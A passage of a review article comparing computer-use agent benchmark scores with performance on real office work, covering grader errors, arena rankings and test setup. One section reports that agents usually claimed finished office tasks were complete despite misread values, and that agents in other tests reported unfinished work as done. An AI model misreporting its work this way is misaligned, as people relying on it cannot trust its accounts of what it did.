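Kodandaram and colleagues warn that the 52.5% success rate applies only to tasks the participants chose to attempt. Some avoided tasks involving banking, passwords or personal documents. Some also gave up on a type of task after repeated failures, and a few stopped asking for advanced formatting in OneNote after it had gone wrong in Word. Giving up on hard tasks raises the success rate, but the effect of leaving out sensitive ones is unknown. Suppose, purely for illustration, that participants held back a quarter of the tasks they wanted to delegate. The success rate on all the tasks they wanted to delegate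 could then be anywhere from 39%, if the agent would have failed every withheld task, to 64%, if it would have completed them all.

The same selection affects the comparison between models. The researchers later ran all 1,258 commands with four other models, opening the application afresh each time. A Claude Sonnet model completed 48.5%, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use 43.9%, UI-TARS 39.8% and Qwen3-VL 37.9%. The participants had adapted to GPT-5, so the commands under-represent the tasks that GPT-5 was bad at, including tasks that another model could have done. GPT-5's four-point lead over Claude was not statistically significant.

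In interviews, the participants hoped that agents would not only complete tasks but also help them get out of unfamiliar screens, understand error messages and learn an application. A completion rate doesn't measure this help, although an agent that explains where to find the margin settings may be more useful to someone than one that changes the margins correctly half the time.

### Finished projects turned into tests

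*Agents' Last Exam* (2026) combines professionals' own work with automatic grading. More than 250 experts helped produce over 1,000 tasks in 55 fields, chosen with the help of O\*NET. Snorkel AI's announcement describes each task as a project that an expert had already delivered. The agent works on a real machine until it has finished, and a program then checks the files it leaves behind.

At launch, the best agent passed 26% of the tasks in *Agents' Last Exam*. The benchmark is better known for the much lower average pass rate on its hardest tier, which was 2.6% in the original abstract and is below 1% in the current version. That average covers a range of models and harnesses, so it is a poor measure of the best agent's ability. Since existing models do not get worse, the drop must come from a change in the tasks, the tier or the agents included.

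Later scores are much higher. Snorkel AI's archived leaderboard, for a version with 147 public tasks, lists Claude Opus 5.5 first with a pass rate of 38.2%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra (34.2%) and GPT-6 Sol (32.2%). On the current leaderboard, GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score, 47.5%, on version 1.1, which Snorkel AI says has 122 tasks. Because the tasks changed, the rise from 26% to 47.5% can't be credited entirely to better agents.

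The archived leaderboard also lists costs. If its totals cover one run of the 147 public tasks, Opus 5.5 cost about $24 for each task it passed and GPT-6 Sol cost about $7. GPT-6 Sol may well be the better choice for an employer who has to check the work anyway.

Automatic grading makes the results repeatable, but once the task is written, no one asks the expert whether the agent's version would have satisfied the client. The tasks also come from delivered projects, whose requirements were already settled, so the test leaves out the calls in which a client changes their mind. SWE-bench similarly starts from changes that programmers have already accepted.

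The Remote Labor Index uses human judges to evaluate agents on freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. An agent succeeds if the judges find its work at least as good as a paid professional's. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best success rate rose from 2.5% at the benchmark's release to 15.8%, achieved by Claude Fable 5. Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, succeeded on 8.3% of the projects. Little of that difference can be attributed to the judges alone, because OSWorld has no tasks comparable to a full architectural design or an animated film. The judges apply a client's standard, but they are not the clients who paid for the projects.

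Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, call it a mistake to choose a benchmark's fields by their share of GDP or from O\*NET, as *Agents' Last Exam* does. Their benchmark, GDPx, has 206 tasks in fields where they expect the strongest models to be worth their price, such as chip design, finance and law, and it leaves out government and real estate. This selection makes sense for a company deciding whether to pay for the best model, but it would be a bad basis for estimating how much office work agents can do, since it excludes the ordinary work that most people are employed for.

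### Whether benchmark rankings match people's judgments

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compare the two kinds of ranking most directly in *Computer Agent Arena*. On their website, a user picks Windows or Ubuntu, sets up a desktop with files or web pages, and writes a task, such as sending a CV to a Slack channel. Two unnamed agents attempt the task at the same time on identical virtual machines. The user watches recordings of both attempts, says whether each agent was correct, and picks the better one or declares a tie. The site reveals the agents' names only after the user has made these judgments.

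The researchers kept 2,201 of 3,418 votes, from 1,058 users and on 12 agents. They turn the votes into Elo ratings, the system used for ranking chess players. If one agent's rating is D points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is:

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

Claude Sonnet 4 came first with 1,167 points and Claude 3.7 Sonnet second with 1,140. For a 27-point lead, the formula predicts that users will prefer Sonnet 4 about 54% of the time, slightly more often than chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last with 829 points, and the formula predicts that users will prefer Sonnet 4 to it 87% of the time.

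The paper reports "striking ranking reversals" between the arena and existing benchmarks. The table ranks the five agents with the most published results against each other. WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, which test agents on live websites, have no result for Claude Sonnet 4.

| Agent | Arena | OSWorld | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
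| UI-TARS-1.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Operator | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |

The arena column uses the leaderboard's order. The paper's comparison chart swaps UI-TARS-1.5 and Operator, which makes the arena's disagreement with OSWorld look larger. In the leaderboard's order, the arena and OSWorld differ only in second and third place, which gives a rank correlation of 0.9 (1 means the same order and −1 the reverse). In the chart's order, the correlation is 0.7. The arena's correlation is only 0.2 with WebVoyager and 0.4 with Online-Mind2Web. The samples of agents are tiny, but they suggest that OSWorld was a decent guide to users' preferences among the agents of 2025 and that the website benchmarks were not.

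Wang, Wang and colleagues also argue that fixed benchmarks often overestimate agents, because developers tune agents to a narrow range of tasks. They sorted 1,000 user tasks by whether they resembled OSWorld's, and UI-TARS-1.5 ranked higher on the tasks that did. That supports their claim about tuning, at least for one agent. But ratings only compare agents with each other, so they can't show that a benchmark score is too high. Users judged 52.0% of Claude Sonnet 4's attempts correct, compared with its score of 43.9% on OSWorld-Verified, which if anything suggests that the benchmark underestimates the agent. The users' tasks may have been easier, or people watching a recording may miss errors that a grading program would catch.

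Correctness influenced users' choices most. When agents completed about the same amount of work, users favoured those that noticed and fixed their own mistakes or asked a sensible question. Operator ranked above CoAct-1, an agent that can run code, although users judged fewer of Operator's attempts correct (37.4% against 41.8%). There were only 110 votes on CoAct-1, so the difference in correctness could be due to chance.

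Tests on users' tasks also sometimes rank models differently. In the arena, users judged 34.3% of GPT-5's attempts correct, well below the share for Claude Sonnet 4, but GPT-5 did slightly better than a Claude Sonnet model on the blind participants' commands. This may be because agents in the arena worked from screenshots, while OLLA also gave them a text list of the controls on the screen.

Epoch AI's more recent results also show a gap between benchmark scores and performance on real work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts GPT-6 Astra at 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164 on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The two models also tied at 65% on tasks from Epoch's own work. Their successors roughly tie on the index and are less than a point apart on *Agents' Last Exam*, but Fable 5.2 leads by 17 points on Epoch's work.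 If the tasks and rubrics stayed the same between the two rounds, OpenAI's new model did no better than GPT-6 Astra on that work, even though it improved on benchmarks.

Mowshowitz (2026) offers a possible explanation in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Drawing on users' reactions, he says that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems and is good at producing what an AI grader will like, but struggles to work out what the user wants. Such a model would do well on precisely specified tasks and worse when an employer expects it to infer missing details. The explanation fits Epoch's examples, but reactions collected after a launch are not a representative sample. Kan and colleagues also rank the same model first on GDPx, despite its weak software engineering, so it does not do poorly on all professionals' tasks.

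### Precision, repeatability and causes

These designs are strongest on validity, meaning how well a score reflects what someone needs, but they vary in how much of the work is real. Epoch AI supplies the tasks and judges the results. METR's maintainers only judge results, and the experts behind *Agents' Last Exam* only supply tasks. Of the arena's 1,058 users, 821 were paid crowd workers who had to think of a task to take part, so many of the tasks may be things nobody needed done.

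Tests on real users' and employers' tasks usually have small or lopsided samples. The eight blind participants gave over a thousand commands, but the published margin of error of about three points treats every command as independent. Each person repeated habits over three weeks, so the real uncertainty is larger. Epoch's October results cover five categories of work at one research organisation, so a very bad result in a single category could account for much of a 17-point gap. *Agents' Last Exam* has 122 tasks, which still leaves a margin of about nine points either way around a score of 47.5%. METR's sample is small too, but the maintainers of all three projects accepted clearly fewer patches than passed the tests, so one strict reviewer is unlikely to explain the result.

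Such tests are slow to repeat because maintainers or Epoch's staff must spend more hours on every new model. Their standards may also shift as they see more AI-written work, and most arena tasks are run only once. Replaying recorded commands, as Kodandaram and colleagues did, takes less work, but it loses some of the realism because a freshly opened application lacks the clutter of the participant's working day.

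Of these studies, METR's is the best at isolating a cause, because the patch stays the same and only the judge changes. The arena similarly compares two agents on the same task and machine. None of the studies isolates the effect of working conditions. When an agent fails a task at Epoch, the reason could be the length of the task, a vague request, missing background or a demanding reviewer, and the score doesn't show which. The blind participants' computers presumably showed notifications and update dialogs, but the study did not compare interrupted commands with uninterrupted ones. Running a recorded command twice, once with a notification and once without, would combine a real user's task with the paired design of the interruption experiments.

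## How scoring and test setup change the measured gap

Some of the gap between benchmark scores and performance at work could come from the tests themselves. Graders sometimes reject correct work, but the audits so far suggest that this lowers scores by at most about ten points, too little to explain the large drops on cross-application and long tasks. The test setup can affect scores much more than grading errors do. Agents do better or worse depending on the screen size, the step budget and whether they can run code. In December 2026 the best agents scored 98% on a set of office tasks in a browser, so operating common office software is no longer the main obstacle for them.

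### How often graders are wrong

A false fail is a correct result that the grader rejects, and a false pass is a wrong result that it accepts. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for false fails in 150 published runs that five benchmarks had scored as failures. GPT-5.5 and a Claude Sonnet model independently read the full record of each run, including screenshots, and judged whether the agent had really failed. Two groups of people then judged 104 of the runs without seeing the models' verdicts. These included every run on which the models disagreed about the verdict or the cause.

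Of the 150 verdicts, 23 were wrong (15.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 10% to 22%). Sixteen were false fails, and seven came from tasks that no agent could have completed as set up. Another five verdicts were unclear.

| Benchmark | Failures audited | False fails | Broken tasks | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified | 57 | 8 | 2 | 17.5% |
| WebArena | 23 | 5 | 0 | 21.7% |
| VisualWebArena | 23 | 3 | 0 | 13.0% |
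| WorkArena | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| AssistantBench | 23 | 0 | 5 | 21.7% |

WebArena's graders rejected acceptable answers that did not match the stored ones, and OSWorld's graders missed valid alternative solutions. One OSWorld task asked for the battery percentage on a virtual machine that has no battery. In AssistantBench, which asks questions about the live web, an agent trying to find a restaurant was directed to a search engine that returned an error, and it then ran into a CAPTCHA. Dong and colleagues reasonably count that task as broken, but an employee could run into the same CAPTCHA, so removing all such tasks would also remove some interruptions that occur in real work.

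The 15.3% figure depends a good deal on the reviewer. On the 104 runs that everyone reviewed, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% according to the Claude model to 20.2% according to one of the human groups. GPT-5.5 also found fewer false fails without screenshots (8 instead of 14).

Dong and colleagues audited only failures, so their results don't show how common false passes are. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Reward Modeling*, checked both passes and failures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 361 OSWorld-Verified tasks and found no false passes. This suggests that false passes had little effect on this agent's score. OSWorld's graders can still be too lenient, since some of the serious errors that Epoch AI found in about 10% of the benchmark's tasks would let incorrect work pass.

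False passes are more common when a language model does the grading. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared model judges' verdicts with people's on web tasks. The judge from the WebVoyager benchmark passed at least 45% of the runs that people considered failures, and WebJudge, the judge for Online-Mind2Web, passed at least 22%. An agent that completed 40% of tasks would score 67% if the WebVoyager judge accepted all its correct runs and 45% of its failures (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.45 = 0.67). Lenient judging may be part of the reason these two benchmarks' rankings matched users' preferences poorly in Computer Agent Arena.

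### How false fails lower a score

Suppose that an agent really completes a share s of its tasks, and that the grader rejects a share f of its correct results and accepts a share g of its incorrect ones. Its measured success is then:

measured success = s(1 − f) + (1 − s)g

Cui and colleagues' audit gives real values for the formula. The graders passed about 202 of Claude Sonnet 4.5's 361 runs, a score of 55.9%. Two reviewers then agreed that 34 of the failed runs were correct. In one, the agent used typed commands to change the Chrome browser's language to Korean, as the task required, but the grader did not recognise this method. In another, the agent had to name a photo after the mountain it showed. It wrote "Mount Huashan.jpg", but the grader accepted only "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg".

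Adding the 34 runs gives 236 successes, so s is 65.4%. The graders rejected 34 of the 236 correct results, so f is 14.4%, and g is zero. The formula then gives 0.654 × 0.856 ≈ 56%, which matches the published score apart from rounding. False fails therefore lowered the agent's score by about nine and a half points.

The 14.4% is a share of correct results, whereas Dong and colleagues' 10.7% for false fails is a share of failures. False fails make up a larger share of failures as agents improve, because better agents have fewer real failures. If graders wrongly rejected 5% of correct results, false fails would be about 5% of the failures of an agent that actually completes half its tasks, but about half the failures of one that completes 95%. The leading agents' failures therefore most need auditing, but the audited runs come from older models.

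The false-fail rate on OSWorld-Verified has probably fallen since Cui and colleagues' check. The leading agent scored 90.2% in August, so unless false passes raised that score, the graders rejected at most 9.8% of its correct results. XLANG may have repaired some graders, or developers may have learned which solutions the graders accept.

### Whether graders reject long cross-application work more often

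If graders reject the same share of correct results on every kind of task, false fails make gaps between those kinds look smaller. For example, with a false-fail rate f of 14.4%, true success rates of 80% on single-application tasks and 60% on cross-application tasks would appear as 68.5% and 51.4%, shrinking the gap from 20 points to 17. In an interruption experiment, the relative drop would not change, because the clean and interrupted scores would both fall by the same proportion.

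False fails can create a gap only if graders reject a larger share of correct work on one kind of task than on the other. Suppose an agent correctly completes 80% of both single-application and cross-application tasks, but graders reject 5% of its correct results on single-application tasks and 20% on cross-application tasks. Its measured success would be 76% and 64%, a 12-point gap caused entirely by grading.

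Nobody has shown that graders treat cross-application tasks this way. Dong and colleagues do not split their results by task length or number of applications, and the differences between benchmarks don't answer the question. WebArena, where few tasks cross between sites, had one of the highest shares of wrong verdicts, while WorkArena, which uses the business software ServiceNow, had none.

Long tasks should still produce more false fails, because each extra checkpoint is another chance for a mistaken rejection. If a grader wrongly fails a correct checkpoint 0.5% of the time, and its mistakes are independent, it rejects 0.5% of perfect results on a task with one checkpoint. On a task with 27 checkpoints, the average in OSWorld 2.0, it rejects 1 − 0.995²⁷ ≈ 12.7%. Partial scores are affected much less, because one mistake removes credit for only one checkpoint.

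Model judges also have trouble with long runs. WebVoyager's judge receives at most the last 30 screenshots by default, so it could miss a mistake early in a 200-step run. But a judge given every screenshot has to find one important detail among hundreds of images. Rosset and colleagues' judge instead selects the most relevant screenshots for each requirement, which cut its rate of false passes to between 1% and 8%. Cui and colleagues found that a judge reading only the record of a run became less accurate as they allowed agents more steps, while one that could also inspect the computer afterwards did not.

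Even so, false fails would have to be implausibly common to explain the largest drops. In WindowsWorld, Gemini 3 Flash completed 35.9% of the single-application tasks and 17.5% of the cross-application tasks at the next level. If it was equally good at both, and the first group was graded correctly, the graders would have to have rejected about half of its correct cross-application results. Under the same assumptions, they would have to have rejected about three quarters of Claude Opus 4.8's correct results on OSWorld 2.0 to explain its fall from 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified to 20.6%. No audit has found error rates close to these. Grading errors could account for a gap of a few points, but probably not for drops this large.

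### Office work in a browser

The best evidence on how well agents now operate office software is Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (8 December 2026). Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models independently of their developers, built a benchmark of 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. It found that the best models had already saturated the benchmark and published the findings instead.

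Each task has a short brief and one or more files in a real OneDrive folder. The agent sees only screenshots. It can click, type, scroll and switch tabs, but it can't read the page's text or open the files directly. Most tasks allow 120 turns, with 50 more if the agent has to deliver a second file. A program checks the saved files item by item and gives partial credit. In an illustrative task, the agent fills in the June total in a small table of office supplies, and the program checks that the cell contains 200 and that the other cells haven't changed.

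GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98%, and GPT-6.1 Sol scored 97%. These scores include partial credit, but the share of tasks Opus 5.5 fully completed was nearly as high, at about 96%. It scored 100% on 50 of the 52 tasks and earned roughly half the points on the other two, which required following a drawn line. Those two tasks also determined the order of the top four models.

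To make the tasks harder, Artificial Analysis revised them until a model failed, removed shortcuts, and gave more weight to the parts that had caused failures. None of these changes produced fair tasks that separated the best models by how well they used the browser. Unfair tasks, such as ones with vague instructions, would have been easy to write, but failing them would be weak evidence that a model uses a browser poorly.

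In an audit of seven models, five lost no points to mistakes in clicking, typing or saving. Misread values caused 48% to 100% of the lost points, depending on the model. For four of the models, 29% to 54% of the lost points were on items the model got wrong on every attempt, so running the task again would not have helped with those items.

The agents seldom reported these mistakes. In 349 (87%) of the 400 finished attempts that lost points, the agent ended by reporting that the work was done, without mentioning any limitation. Agents in OSWorld 2.0 and SWE-CoWork also reported unfinished work as complete, but a misread value is harder to catch than a missing document, because a sales figure of 1,380 copied as 1,830 looks like any other number. In cross-application work, the agent might then put the wrong figure in a report and an email, and both would match the copied figure.

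This is strong evidence that operating office software in a browser is no longer the obstacle for the best agents, but it does not show that office work as a whole is solved. Artificial Analysis' description of the benchmark's design does not state how many tasks use more than one program. Some tasks require a second file, but both files could be spreadsheets. The design also includes no deliberate pop-ups or messages during a task. Some dialogs may have appeared anyway because the tests used the live web versions of the programs, but without a comparison there is no way to know whether they affected the scores.

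Artificial Analysis also built 25 longer banking tasks, which are closer to the work the main tasks leave out. The agent gets a median of ten source files and between 350 and 900 turns. A result of 98% on the 52 shorter tasks doesn't show how well an agent would do on these longer ones.

The result changes how to read older failures. Much of the evidence in WindowsWorld and the interruption experiments comes from agents that still had trouble finding buttons or typing file names. If the best models have overcome those problems, their remaining failures on cross-application work are more likely to come from misreading, forgetting or stopping too early than from trouble handling windows.

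### Code tools against screen control

Artificial Analysis repeated the office tasks with tools for running code and viewing images instead of a browser. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher and cost much less. An attempt by GPT-6.1 Terra cost about $0.09 with code, compared with $0.17 in the browser, and an attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $0.94, compared with $2.90. On the banking tasks, code reduced Terra's cost by about 80%.

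Code also makes misreading less likely, because a script reads a cell's stored value rather than a picture of it. Nearly all of the top models' losses in the browser were on the two line-following tasks, so most of their gain from code must have come from those tasks. A file may record which two shapes a line connects, in which case the agent would not need to trace the line by eye.

Earlier comparisons seem to contradict this result. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUI vs. CLI*, gave two groups of agents the same 440 tasks in 18 desktop applications, with the same instructions, starting files and graders. One group used only the screen. The other used a fixed set of commands for each application and could not write its own programs to edit the files.

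| Model | Screen only | Fixed commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | not tested | 48.2% |

All three models tested with both the screen and the command line did about twice as well with the screen, mainly because the commands did not cover everything the applications can do. Missing or faulty commands caused 94% of the failures in a sample of 80 command-line runs. When Zhou and colleagues repaired the commands, the best command-line success rate rose to 69.3%. That figure is an upper limit, because the repairs drew on what the graders would check.

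The two studies are therefore compatible. An agent that can write any program does slightly better than one using the screen, while an agent with an incomplete set of commands does worse. *OpenComputer* (2026) likewise found that screen agents passed more of 343 shared tasks than a command-line agent, although the command-line agent took half as long or less. *GUI vs. CLI* took most of its tasks from the same collection, so this result is not independent support.

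The gap between using a screen and using text commands can be small when both offer the same operations. In *Computer-Use Agents Are Embodied Generalists*, Aggarwal and Welleck (2026) gave the same model either on-screen buttons or equivalent text commands to a programming interface (API), which lets software send requests to other software directly. The scores were within four points on four kinds of task, such as finding a place in a simulated building. None of the tasks was office work, but the result suggests that screens alone don't greatly handicap recent models.

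Code access matters for realism because it lets an agent bypass the graphical interface, where many interruptions appear. If an agent edits a workbook with a Python script, an update notice over the Excel window doesn't hide anything it needs, and a notification that takes keyboard focus doesn't interrupt it. The agent also looks at the computer less often. In Gu and colleagues' phone experiments, command-line agents took about 11 steps per task, roughly half as many as screen agents.

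Other interruptions remain. An expired login returns an error message instead of a login page, and a slow server still delays replies. A colleague can save a new version of the file while the script is working on the old one. The agent may then overwrite the colleague's changes without seeing the warning Excel would have shown.

Some dialogs that look like interruptions are meant to prevent mistakes. *GUIOpsBench* (2026) examines how people manage cloud services, the rented computers and databases that many companies run on, and reports that they completed 89% of routine operations entirely on screen. One reason is that the control pages show the effects of a change and ask for confirmation, whereas a direct API call can skip both steps. An agent that deletes a database with a single command avoids the dialog, but it also loses a chance to check that it has chosen the right database.

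A test that gives agents code tools can be realistic even though it differs from human work. If a company would let its agent run scripts, a benchmark that forbids them measures a slower and more expensive way of working than the company would use. Scores earned with scripts are weaker evidence for software that an agent can only operate by clicking. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends using direct calls where they are adequate and the screen where they are not. That seems right for most offices, and a benchmark could reflect it by publishing separate scores for each method.

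Cross-application work isn't easy even without a screen. AutomationBench-AA has 657 workflow tasks in 40 simulated business applications, which agents operate entirely through APIs while following business rules. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the share of objectives agents met in finance tasks was about half that in customer support and operations tasks. Agents in this test never have to find a window or close a pop-up, so their failures must have other causes.

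### The case for controlled environments

Ordinary pop-ups make a test more like real work, but they also make its results harder to interpret. UiPath, a company that sells office automation software, argues that most benchmarks use applications as a customer would, without controlling the underlying data and settings. A pop-up, a layout change or a background event can then make two runs of the same task different. If a pop-up lowers success by 15 percentage points and happens to appear in 30% of one agent's runs but 10% of another's, the first agent would score 3 points lower by chance alone.

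UiPath's benchmark, UI-CUBE, avoids this by using imitations of business programs such as Salesforce, SAP and Workday, which the harness can reset exactly. *UI-CUBE* (Cristescu, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes graders that read the program's internal records instead of the screen, so a moved button doesn't affect the grading, though it can still cause the agent to make mistakes. For a leave request, the grader looks through the list of submitted requests and checks the dates.

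This control let the researchers measure the effect of screen resolution by running the same tasks at three settings. On simple tasks, Claude Computer Use 4.0 fell from 89.0% on the smallest screen to 37.5% on a 4K screen, and OpenAI's agent fell from 91.2% to 35.3%. Both drops are larger than almost any effect in the interruption experiments. The agents date from 2025, so newer models may cope better, but the result shows how much a harness can affect scores. A similar fault may explain Claude Sonnet 4.5's score of zero on WindowsWorld's easiest level.

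A benchmark with a controlled environment can still have other setup problems. The best agent completed 84.8% of UI-CUBE's simple tasks but only 19.4% of its complex ones, which include copying data between sources and filing expense reports. People who were new to the programs completed 97.9% of the simple tasks and 61.2% of the complex ones. Cristescu and colleagues call the agents' drop a "capability cliff" and attribute it to basic limits in memory and planning. But UiPath allowed agents at most 50 steps, while people averaged about 73 steps on the copying tasks and 75 on the business-process tasks. Steps may be counted differently for agents and people, but some agents could have run out of steps. The complex-task scores also fit a total of 67 tasks better than the 90 in the published description.

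Controlling the environment also keeps results comparable over time, unlike results from different OSWorld 2.0 releases. But an environment without disruptions can't be used to test how agents handle them. UI-CUBE partly addresses this by building some problems into its tasks, such as a connection that times out.

Researchers can also add interruptions while keeping test conditions controlled. Dong and colleagues suggest generating network delays and small interface changes from a fixed random seed, a number that makes a program produce the same "random" events each time. Every agent would face the same disturbances, and researchers could repeat the test exactly. OSWorld-Noisy already works much like this. Artificial Analysis' office tasks would suit such an experiment because an agent that scores 98% without interruptions has few other failures that could hide their effect.
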